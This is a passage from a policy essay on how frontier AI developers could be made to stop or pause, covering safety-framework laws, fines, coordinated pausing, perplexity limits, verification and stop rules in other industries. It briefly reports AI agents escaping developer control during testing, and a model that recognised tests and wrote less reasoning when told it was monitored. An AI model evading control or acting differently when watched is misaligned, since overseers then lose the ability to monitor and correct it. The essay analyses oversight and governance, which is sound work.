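A company can score zero without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also train few models of their own. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves without checking whether it was true. The study also can't show which actions the companies would have taken without the commitments.

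None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would halt a valuable training run. The low score for weight security may be the most relevant result, because Anthropic's old policy made security a condition for continuing. Outsiders could not have confirmed from public documents that most of these companies met even a basic version of that condition.

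### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

Several governments have tried to give safety frameworks legal force.

| Law | In force | Main duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
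| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks; those that signed the Code must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

Illinois' SB 315 takes the same basic approach of attaching legal duties to the developer's own framework.

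If a developer's framework includes a commitment not to release a model, California's SB 53 makes that commitment legally binding. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which provides for fines but not for orders to stop. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of its RAISE Act, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed it.

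The European rules come closest to an external stop condition. Developers that sign the Code agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. xAI's promise that it "will only proceed" on that condition follows the Code's wording closely. The developer still makes the judgment, but the European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of the model, ask for the model to be restricted or withdrawn in Europe, and fine a company that refuses. A withdrawal would cut off Europe's access to the model, but Europe has few frontier developers of its own to protect. The Commission could not stop a company from training or using the same model in California.

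### The right to rewrite

A developer that has a duty to follow its framework can still change it. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a new model scores 60. The developer can't lawfully release the model under that framework, but it can raise the limit to 70 and then release it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nobody has to approve the justification.

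SB 53 does not require developers to list what they changed, although the silent revision study shows why a list would help. Its requirement to justify changes may not work well in practice either. xAI's June 2026 revision came five months after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found no explanation for it. That is hard to reconcile with the law, unless xAI gave one somewhere Zhu did not look.

A developer can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The pause commitment that Anthropic removed in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy, not in the legally binding framework. Anthropic has already revised the framework,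 and Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check its descriptions of the changes.

A reasonable argument for keeping the two documents apart is that companies would promise less if every voluntary promise carried a legal penalty, and the public would lose policies that go beyond what the law requires. But keeping them apart also means that readers can't rely on the state to enforce the more ambitious document.

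Gallagher proposes having someone other than the developers write the standards. In the United States, an independent board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to companies. A comparable body for AI could set minimum conditions for stopping that no company could rewrite on its own. Policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good objection to putting test scores in a statute, but a weaker one against an expert body that can revise them every few months.

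### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model treated as "High" in cyber ability needed safeguards against *misalignment* as well as misuse. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

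OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

No public ruling has settled the dispute. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on an ability that the company can't measure reliably, so it might never have to admit that the duty applies. But if the wording did not reflect what OpenAI meant, a court might hesitate to fine the company for an honest drafting error. SB 53 created no body that could decide such a question before a release.

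Even a clear numerical limit needs someone who can enforce it. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a 50% limit on dishonesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming. Nobody could make xAI withdraw the model, even though its score clearly exceeded the limit.

### A fine compared with a six-week delay

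Estimating the revenue lost to a six-week delay helps show how much a fine might influence a developer. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly what Anthropic was earning in the spring of 2026 (it has grown a great deal since), earns about $2.3 billion in six weeks. Delaying a new model for that long would cost only part of this because customers can keep using the old ones. If it cost a tenth, the developer would lose about $231 million.

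| Penalty | Amount | Compared with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.4% |
| Repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 1.3% |
| EU fine at 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 260% |

A company with this revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The maximum fines under SB 53 would match the cost of the delay only after 231 separate violations, or after 23 if the delay cost only 1% of six weeks' revenue.

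The European fine is large enough to matter, but less so than it appears from the table. The limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company may be much lower than its current turnover. If that figure were $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million, less than the delay would cost. The company would also consider its chance of avoiding a fine. With a one-in-three chance of a $600 million fine, the expected penalty would be $200 million, also less than the cost of the delay.

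The sum leaves out the effect of falling behind rivals, which would make the delay more expensive. It also leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when a government proves that it broke its own rules. That damage could easily exceed $1 million, so SB 53 may influence developers more through disclosure than through its fines.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state can also use other laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in. The suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

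Bonta had more information than the public. His office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and according to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A year earlier, Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

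He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total would be $2.5 billion if the court instead counted every person whom a misleading statement reached and found a million of them.

The more important request is for a court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could stop unsafe testing until OpenAI complied, and OpenAI could not amend it the way it amends its framework, but it would come months or years after the event.

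OpenAI says it has investigated the problem openly and that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI company faces (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

California also stands to lose money if its AI companies slow down. AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI, but after an incident had already embarrassed the company. The state might find it much harder to demand a stop based on a forecast.

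## Stopping only if rivals stop too

A company that halts loses customers to its rivals, just as a state like California hurts its own economy by demanding a halt. Both would lose less if every developer stopped at once. In the earlier inequality, a joint stop lowers C because no rival pulls ahead, and it raises r because no rival goes on building the dangerous model. For these reasons, a conditional promise to stop if the others do is appealing.

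### How the condition changes the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, are deciding whether to pause for ten months. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first. Each developer gets zero if both carry on.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −4, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

A joint pause is worth 3 to each developer because it makes a disaster less likely. But whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops, and 0 instead of −4 if B continues. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

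Now suppose that each developer pauses only while the other does, and that inspectors would notice cheating after one month. Both would then start racing again, so if gains and losses build up evenly, the cheater would gain a tenth of 5 and the victim would lose a tenth of 4.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | −0.4, 0.5 |
| **A continues** | 0.5, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Neither developer gains by cheating any more, so the remaining problem is mutual assurance. Each wants to stop if it expects the other to, but neither wants to stop alone. A doesn't need much trust in B to stop: if p is the probability that B stops, A should stop when 3p − 0.4(1 − p) is more than 0.5p, or when p is above about 14%.

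This would fail if detection were slow. If inspectors needed more than six months to detect cheating, a cheater would gain more than 3 and the original dilemma would return. Even one month may be too long if a model that speeds up research gives the cheater a permanent lead.

The condition can also make the promise worthless. If a developer promises to stop only if all its rivals do, and knows that one of them will refuse, it will never have to stop. A developer with no intention of stopping could make the same promise, so outsiders cannot infer from it that a developer is willing to stop.

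Critics of Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* doubted that every rival would stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls stopping only if rivals do "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Scientific American quotes a sceptic who saw no need even to bring up China, since "Elon Musk would never slow down".

The criticism is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's condition covers developers "at or near the frontier". Anthropic would still be bound by its promise if a company far behind refused to stop. But Anthropic would presumably judge who is near the frontier, and it wrote only that "we expect that we would" slow down or pause. It could make the promise more convincing by naming the rivals it has in mind.

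### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme for joint stops in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
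4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined beforehand.

Under this kind of promise, a developer loses less by honestly reporting a dangerous result than it would if it had promised to stop alone, because its rivals stop too. In the earlier calculation, a company declares a threshold crossed when its suspicion exceeds K/D, where K is the loss from declaring and D is the loss from missing a real crossing. If D is 10 and a joint pause cuts K from 9 to 3, the company declares when its suspicion is above 30% instead of 90%.

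The scheme also gives companies new reasons to dispute test results, because one company's result would halt work at several others. A developer that has fallen behind might report a doubtful result to hold back the leader. Companies would also have to share some details of how they built their models to decide which ones are "similar", and everyone who received a notice would learn that the new ability is achievable.

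Alaga and Schuett describe four ways for developers to coordinate a pause. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, developers sign a joint agreement. In the third, each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses, and only this version binds developers that don't want to take part.

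The loosest version of this approach has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. OpenAI halted training in September 2026, and Anthropic launched a new model two days later.

### What developers and their staff proposed in 2026

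The idea of a shared limit predates this year's proposals. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

Anthropic said in its June essay that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. For this to be credible, several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic did not specify any of these, which are three of the five parts of a stop condition.

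A few days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support the international development of mechanisms for slowing frontier AI if this became necessary, but did not specify when it would be. Inc. Russia reported that summer that the letter had 1,178 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

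The proposals became more specific in November. Pachocki suggested a limit that developers would not cross until they were better at monitoring their models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

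On the same day, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast frontier AI advances. Freedom Bunker reports that the speed limit would replace Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait with a mandatory one of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | What lifts it | Judge |
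|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Left open | Frontier development at several companies | Left open | Left open |
| Pachocki, November | A limit based on perplexity and other measurements, with no number yet | Development beyond the limit | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI | Left open |
| Altman and Brockman, November | A series of capability thresholds | Progress beyond each one | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor models | Left open |
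| Amodei, November | Arrival of a new frontier model | Its use in building later models | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait | A government agency, for extensions |

Amodei's proposal is the most complete because its trigger and end date require little judgment. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Researchers could still use older models, so the wait would keep their best AI assistant a few months out of date. If progress is ninefold a year, a model 60 to 90 days old trails the newest one by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Under the 14-day rule, the factor is only about 1.1.

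The power to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length, because an agency could use it to keep a model from helping to train its successors for as long as the agency thought necessary. No other proposal in the table gives anyone outside the companies a similar power.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This commitment, like Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed AI could be safe, describes a dramatic action but gives no procedure.

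### Perplexity as a shared limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Log-perplexity* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

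OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made his proposal, gives scores on the company's internal code. The third column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
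| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, of an unknown kind |

Perplexity falls during pretraining, so a developer using it as the measure can see a limit approaching and stop before the more dangerous model exists. Tests of biological or cyber ability mostly require a working model. Pachocki also expects perplexity to stay informative, while benchmarks need replacing every few years.

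He says the first limit should depend on monitoring because, as models improve, they get better at recognising tests and the usual ways of checking their behaviour work less well. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives an example from external tests of OpenAI's Astra. The model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and when testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less.

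The biggest weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their scores. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. A developer that reached a limit could move its computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models.

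Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores can be compared directly only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies divide text in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would correct for the different tokens but not for the different test data.

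A binding limit would also give a company near it a reason to score badly, which no company has now. The company could probably make its model slightly worse at predicting the test data without making it less dangerous. An outside body would have to choose the data and keep it secret. Altman and Brockman want other evaluations used alongside perplexity, which would help with all of these problems, but they don't say which evaluations or how much weight each would have.

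### Who has agreed to what

AI executives agree far more on slowing down in principle than on any particular limit. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

In a statement quoted by The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman clarified what he supported: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He accepted that monitoring and safety cases would make progress slower than it could be.

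The companies' later conduct varies:

- **Anthropic** follows its own 14-day rule but had not published perplexity scores when Mowshowitz wrote about OpenAI's. He thinks that securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends. Anthropic's prospectus also told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
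- **Google** kept releasing models through the autumn. Logan Kilpatrick, who works there, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind have cautioned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.
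- **Meta** employees signed the July letter, and the company delayed its Muse model. A delay that Meta chose for itself doesn't commit it to a joint one.
- **xAI** has Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay to its credit, but its June framework says only that it "may" shut a system down.

Chinese developers have shown even less sign of joining. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded in September, describes Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Outside state media, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June essay came days after Anthropic reportedly filed to list its shares.

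President Trump refused in September to support a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". His government has since taken smaller steps, including the voluntary accord with six companies and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments manage an accident, but neither has agreed to stop any AI development.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, without considering any justification. One of these is an agreement to limit output, and a joint pause could count as one because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

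Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds that the legal risk of coordinated pausing depends on how developers arrange it. Developers that each decide independently to pause are fairly safe because they have made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

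A pause needs commitment, notice, verification and penalties to work, but a prosecutor would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed. Removing them to make the pause legally safer would also make it less effective.

Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. When the National Society of Professional Engineers was sued, it argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the purpose of antitrust law, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be kinder to AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before a court had decided. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a friendly federal government can't stop state attorneys general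 from suing.

The antitrust problem has two main remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They have already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. But their guidance would not bind the courts or the states. Congress could solve the problem more thoroughly by requiring the stop, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone. Amodei's waiting period would work this way, but Congress would have to be willing to pass it.

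Altman says that companies don't need an antitrust exemption or new laws to begin. This is true of the measures he was discussing, such as independent auditors and safety cases, which each company can adopt alone. A binding promise to stop together is different because it requires companies to agree with each other. Companies could also use antitrust law as an excuse not to pause. A company that wanted a joint pause could at least publicly ask the two agencies for permission.

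### Checking that a training run has stopped

Outsiders can sometimes see how much power a data centre uses, but this is weak evidence of whether a company has stopped training. The company can use the same chips to serve customers, and its power use might hardly change.

Inspectors could get better evidence inside the data centre. Pretraining links thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a model serving customers can run on many small, separate groups of chips, so an inspector could look for the heavier traffic. The inspector could also ask for a log of what the chips did, rerun a short stretch picked at random, and check that the results match. RL training is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of it producing answers, just as it does for customers. Both of OpenAI's training halts in 2026 involved RL.

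None of this works unless the inspector knows where the chips are, but the count doesn't have to be perfect. If a pretraining run would take three months on all of a company's chips, it would take about 30 months on a hidden tenth of them, even if that tenth had enough memory.

*AI breakout time* (2026) borrows a standard from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to pass a forbidden level of capability. A pause can hold if inspectors are likely to detect the cheating, and others are likely to respond, before that time runs out. The proposal also raises a choice that would divide the companies, between freezing each developer at its present level, which protects the leaders, and letting the others catch up first, which gives them a reason to join.

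Research is the hardest part to verify. In the baseline used earlier, developers make their computing power three times as efficient each year, so a company that stopped large runs for a year but kept improving its methods could come back with a threefold gain. Pachocki notes that AI researchers have sometimes missed simple insights for years, and he thinks models might find many of them as soon as 2027. Inspectors can't easily detect such insights, but developing new methods takes experiments that need chips, so a limit on chips would slow this work without stopping it. Embedded evaluators could see more, but no outside body yet has the job of certifying to one developer that another has stopped.

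### Commitments built into chips

A *hardware-enabled commitment* would build the rule into the chip, so that an owner who accepted it could not later revoke it. In a typical design, a protected part of the chip holds a secret key and counts how much training the chip has done, or how many other chips it is connected to. Beyond an agreed limit, the chip works only if it receives a digitally signed licence, which the owner can't sign alone. For example, the rule might require signatures from three of five parties, including rival companies and governments, and the same three would have to approve any change to the rule. If someone opens the chip to get around the limit, it destroys its key and stops working.

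Chips that wait for each other's licences would stop and start together, which could remove almost all of the victim's loss in the second payoff table. The owner could not quietly buy its release from one friendly counterparty, so this would also solve the problem that Schelling's house buyer had. Verification would be less intrusive because inspectors could check the chips without reading a company's code.

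Some parts of the mechanism already exist. Certain data-centre chips can send a signed statement of the software they are running, and Nvidia has developed software for checking roughly where its chips are. The rest exists only as designs and prototypes. The difficult parts are a reliable count of training across thousands of chips, protection that can withstand a state with a laboratory, and licences controlled jointly by several parties that distrust one another. Older chips would lack the protected hardware, so owners would have to register them, accept inspections or retire them. A flaw in the mechanism could also let an attacker switch off chips that hospitals or banks depend on.

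Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up development of this kind of technology now, so that parties who don't trust each other could make an agreement later. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they argue that the government can't choose a verified slowdown in an emergency if nobody has built the means to verify one. If AI crossed a danger threshold, they would prefer to shift companies' resources from the riskiest research to safety and wider use of existing AI. Developers would lose less from this than from a full stop.

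### Cartels, latecomers and China

The oldest objection to a joint slowdown is that leading companies would use it to form a cartel. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out. He adds that Amodei has a plan to align AI but not the officials who would control it.

The suspicion has some basis. According to Inc. Russia, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, said that strong open-weight models from China could undermine the leading developers' business model. Altman has said that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to justify concentrating control over AI. He said the main difficulty is finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

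A well-designed rule would answer part of this objection. A limit on the most capable models leaves smaller companies free to work below it, and may help them by holding back the leaders, but a rule that only the leaders can afford to follow would hurt smaller companies. The worry about officials is harder to answer. It is a reason to give them narrow powers, such as extending a waiting period after publishing their reasons, rather than a general power to license AI.

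The objection about China is stronger against a long pause than a short wait. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete 90-day halt would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. His proposed wait would use less because other work would continue, but it would recur with every new frontier model. Amodei proposes protecting the lead during a slowdown by continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the problem is manageable.

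Export controls complicate a joint pause. China has little reason to accept limits from a country that is also trying to keep it behind, and the Global Times made roughly this complaint. But a government with fewer chips might gain from a pause that kept the leaders from advancing. Either country could test the other's interest by agreeing to try out verification on a few data centres before either had to stop anything.

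Some of the disagreement would remain even if verification were perfect. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined, including China's. Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause undesirable: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if everyone stopped. In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but the other two reasons given by Amodei, its chief executive, would still apply.

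## Stop rules in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power, medicine and biology

Even a joint pause with perfect verification would depend on people obeying it. Pilots, rocket engineers, reactor operators, doctors and biologists have worked under stop rules for decades. They follow some of these rules almost every time, but airline crews ignore one of the clearest about 97% of the time.

### Pilots who land anyway

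An airliner coming in to land must be at the right speed, on the right path and ready for landing by a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable*, and the crew must *go around*, which means climbing away and trying again. This usually takes some extra fuel and a few minutes.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation report, cites industry data showing that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95–97% of those to landing. At the top of both ranges, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and crews would land from 388 of them and go around on 12.

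To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots. It randomly assigned those who had done both to recall either a go-around or an unstable landing. Company pressure explained very little, as both groups rated its influence at about 1.3 on a four-point scale. The groups differed mainly in how dangerous the situation had seemed, rating the risk at 4.2 out of 6 for go-arounds and 2.4 for landings. Memory may exaggerate this gap, because a landing that ended well looks safer afterwards. Still, many of the pilots who had landed thought they shouldn't have.

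Pilots also found the limits unrealistic, and fewer than half of those who recalled landing outside them expected a reprimand. Managers paid little attention. Most airlines' policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds a single limit, but companies that discussed their monitoring with the project said their systems flagged only approaches that exceeded two or more, so the people who were supposed to enforce the rule didn't see many of the breaches.

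Pilots also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because one career includes too few landings from unstable approaches to show the risk. Suppose that one such landing in 100,000 ends in an accident (an invented figure). A pilot who makes 12 of them a year for 30 years has a 99.6% chance of never having an accident from one. But across 30 million flights a year, with 4% of approaches unstable and pilots landing from 97% of those, there would be about 12 accidents a year.

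The pilots have a point about the limits, because going around is also risky. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The report's estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents is also unreliable. It seems to come from multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of *runway excursions* (aircraft leaving the runway) that a go-around could have avoided, but these are different groups of accidents.

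A couple of airlines told the project that their crews complied almost every time, so widespread disobedience isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic warnings, targets for compliance, and a follow-up without punishment after every unstable landing. With an automatic warning, the captain no longer has to judge whether the condition applies, and a junior co-pilot doesn't have to challenge the captain's judgment.

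### The launch constraint on the space shuttle

Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eaten 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the 0.090 inches they had calculated as the worst case. The gas had also damaged the backup.

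NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded with a *launch constraint*. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) quotes Marshall's definition. A serious problem counts as a constraint until engineers resolve it or have sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed the constraint in July and then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the constraint required him to check whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience. This is a much weaker test than the one in Marshall's definition, since damage that has happened before can happen again. Gas damaged nozzle O-rings on at least two of the six flights.

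The Presidential Commission found that the managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had asked NASA to close the problem in its records, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but NASA staff marked the problem as closed anyway, which he called an error. Challenger therefore flew without even a recorded waiver. It broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

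The joint that failed was between two segments of the booster, not at the nozzle, and Mulloy had put no separate constraint on the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the nozzle damage should have cast doubt on the calculations for both kinds of joint. But a constraint that actually stopped launches would have kept Challenger on the ground whichever joint it applied to.

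The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the commission's view that managers broke the rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that a launch constraint at NASA guaranteed an extra review and was never meant to halt flights. A waiver was a signed document showing that the review had taken place. She found that managers and engineers, working together, repeatedly noticed damage, took it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, that decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*.

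Vaughan's account also explains how senior managers missed the problem without anyone deliberately hiding it. Reviews at the lowest level involved thick packs of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. She is persuasive about people's motives, but her account makes the constraint look worse as a stop rule, because a rule that a manager can satisfy by reviewing the problem and signing a form will seldom stop anything.

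The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. They lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. If they had included the flights without damage, they would have found that O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

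### Davis-Besse and the ordinary reactor shutdown

American nuclear plants shut down fairly often because a limit in their operating licence requires it. For example, if operators find coolant leaking through the metal that contains the reactor's pressure, they typically have six hours to shut the reactor down and 36 to cool it. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within four hours of starting the shutdown. A plant can ask the NRC for temporary relief from a limit, but must justify the request. Without that relief, its managers must shut the reactor down even if they consider the risk acceptable.

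The inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was an exception to this pattern. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by 31 December, which would require a shutdown. According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done so by late autumn. An NRC official told Ideastream that the date had never been a regulatory requirement.

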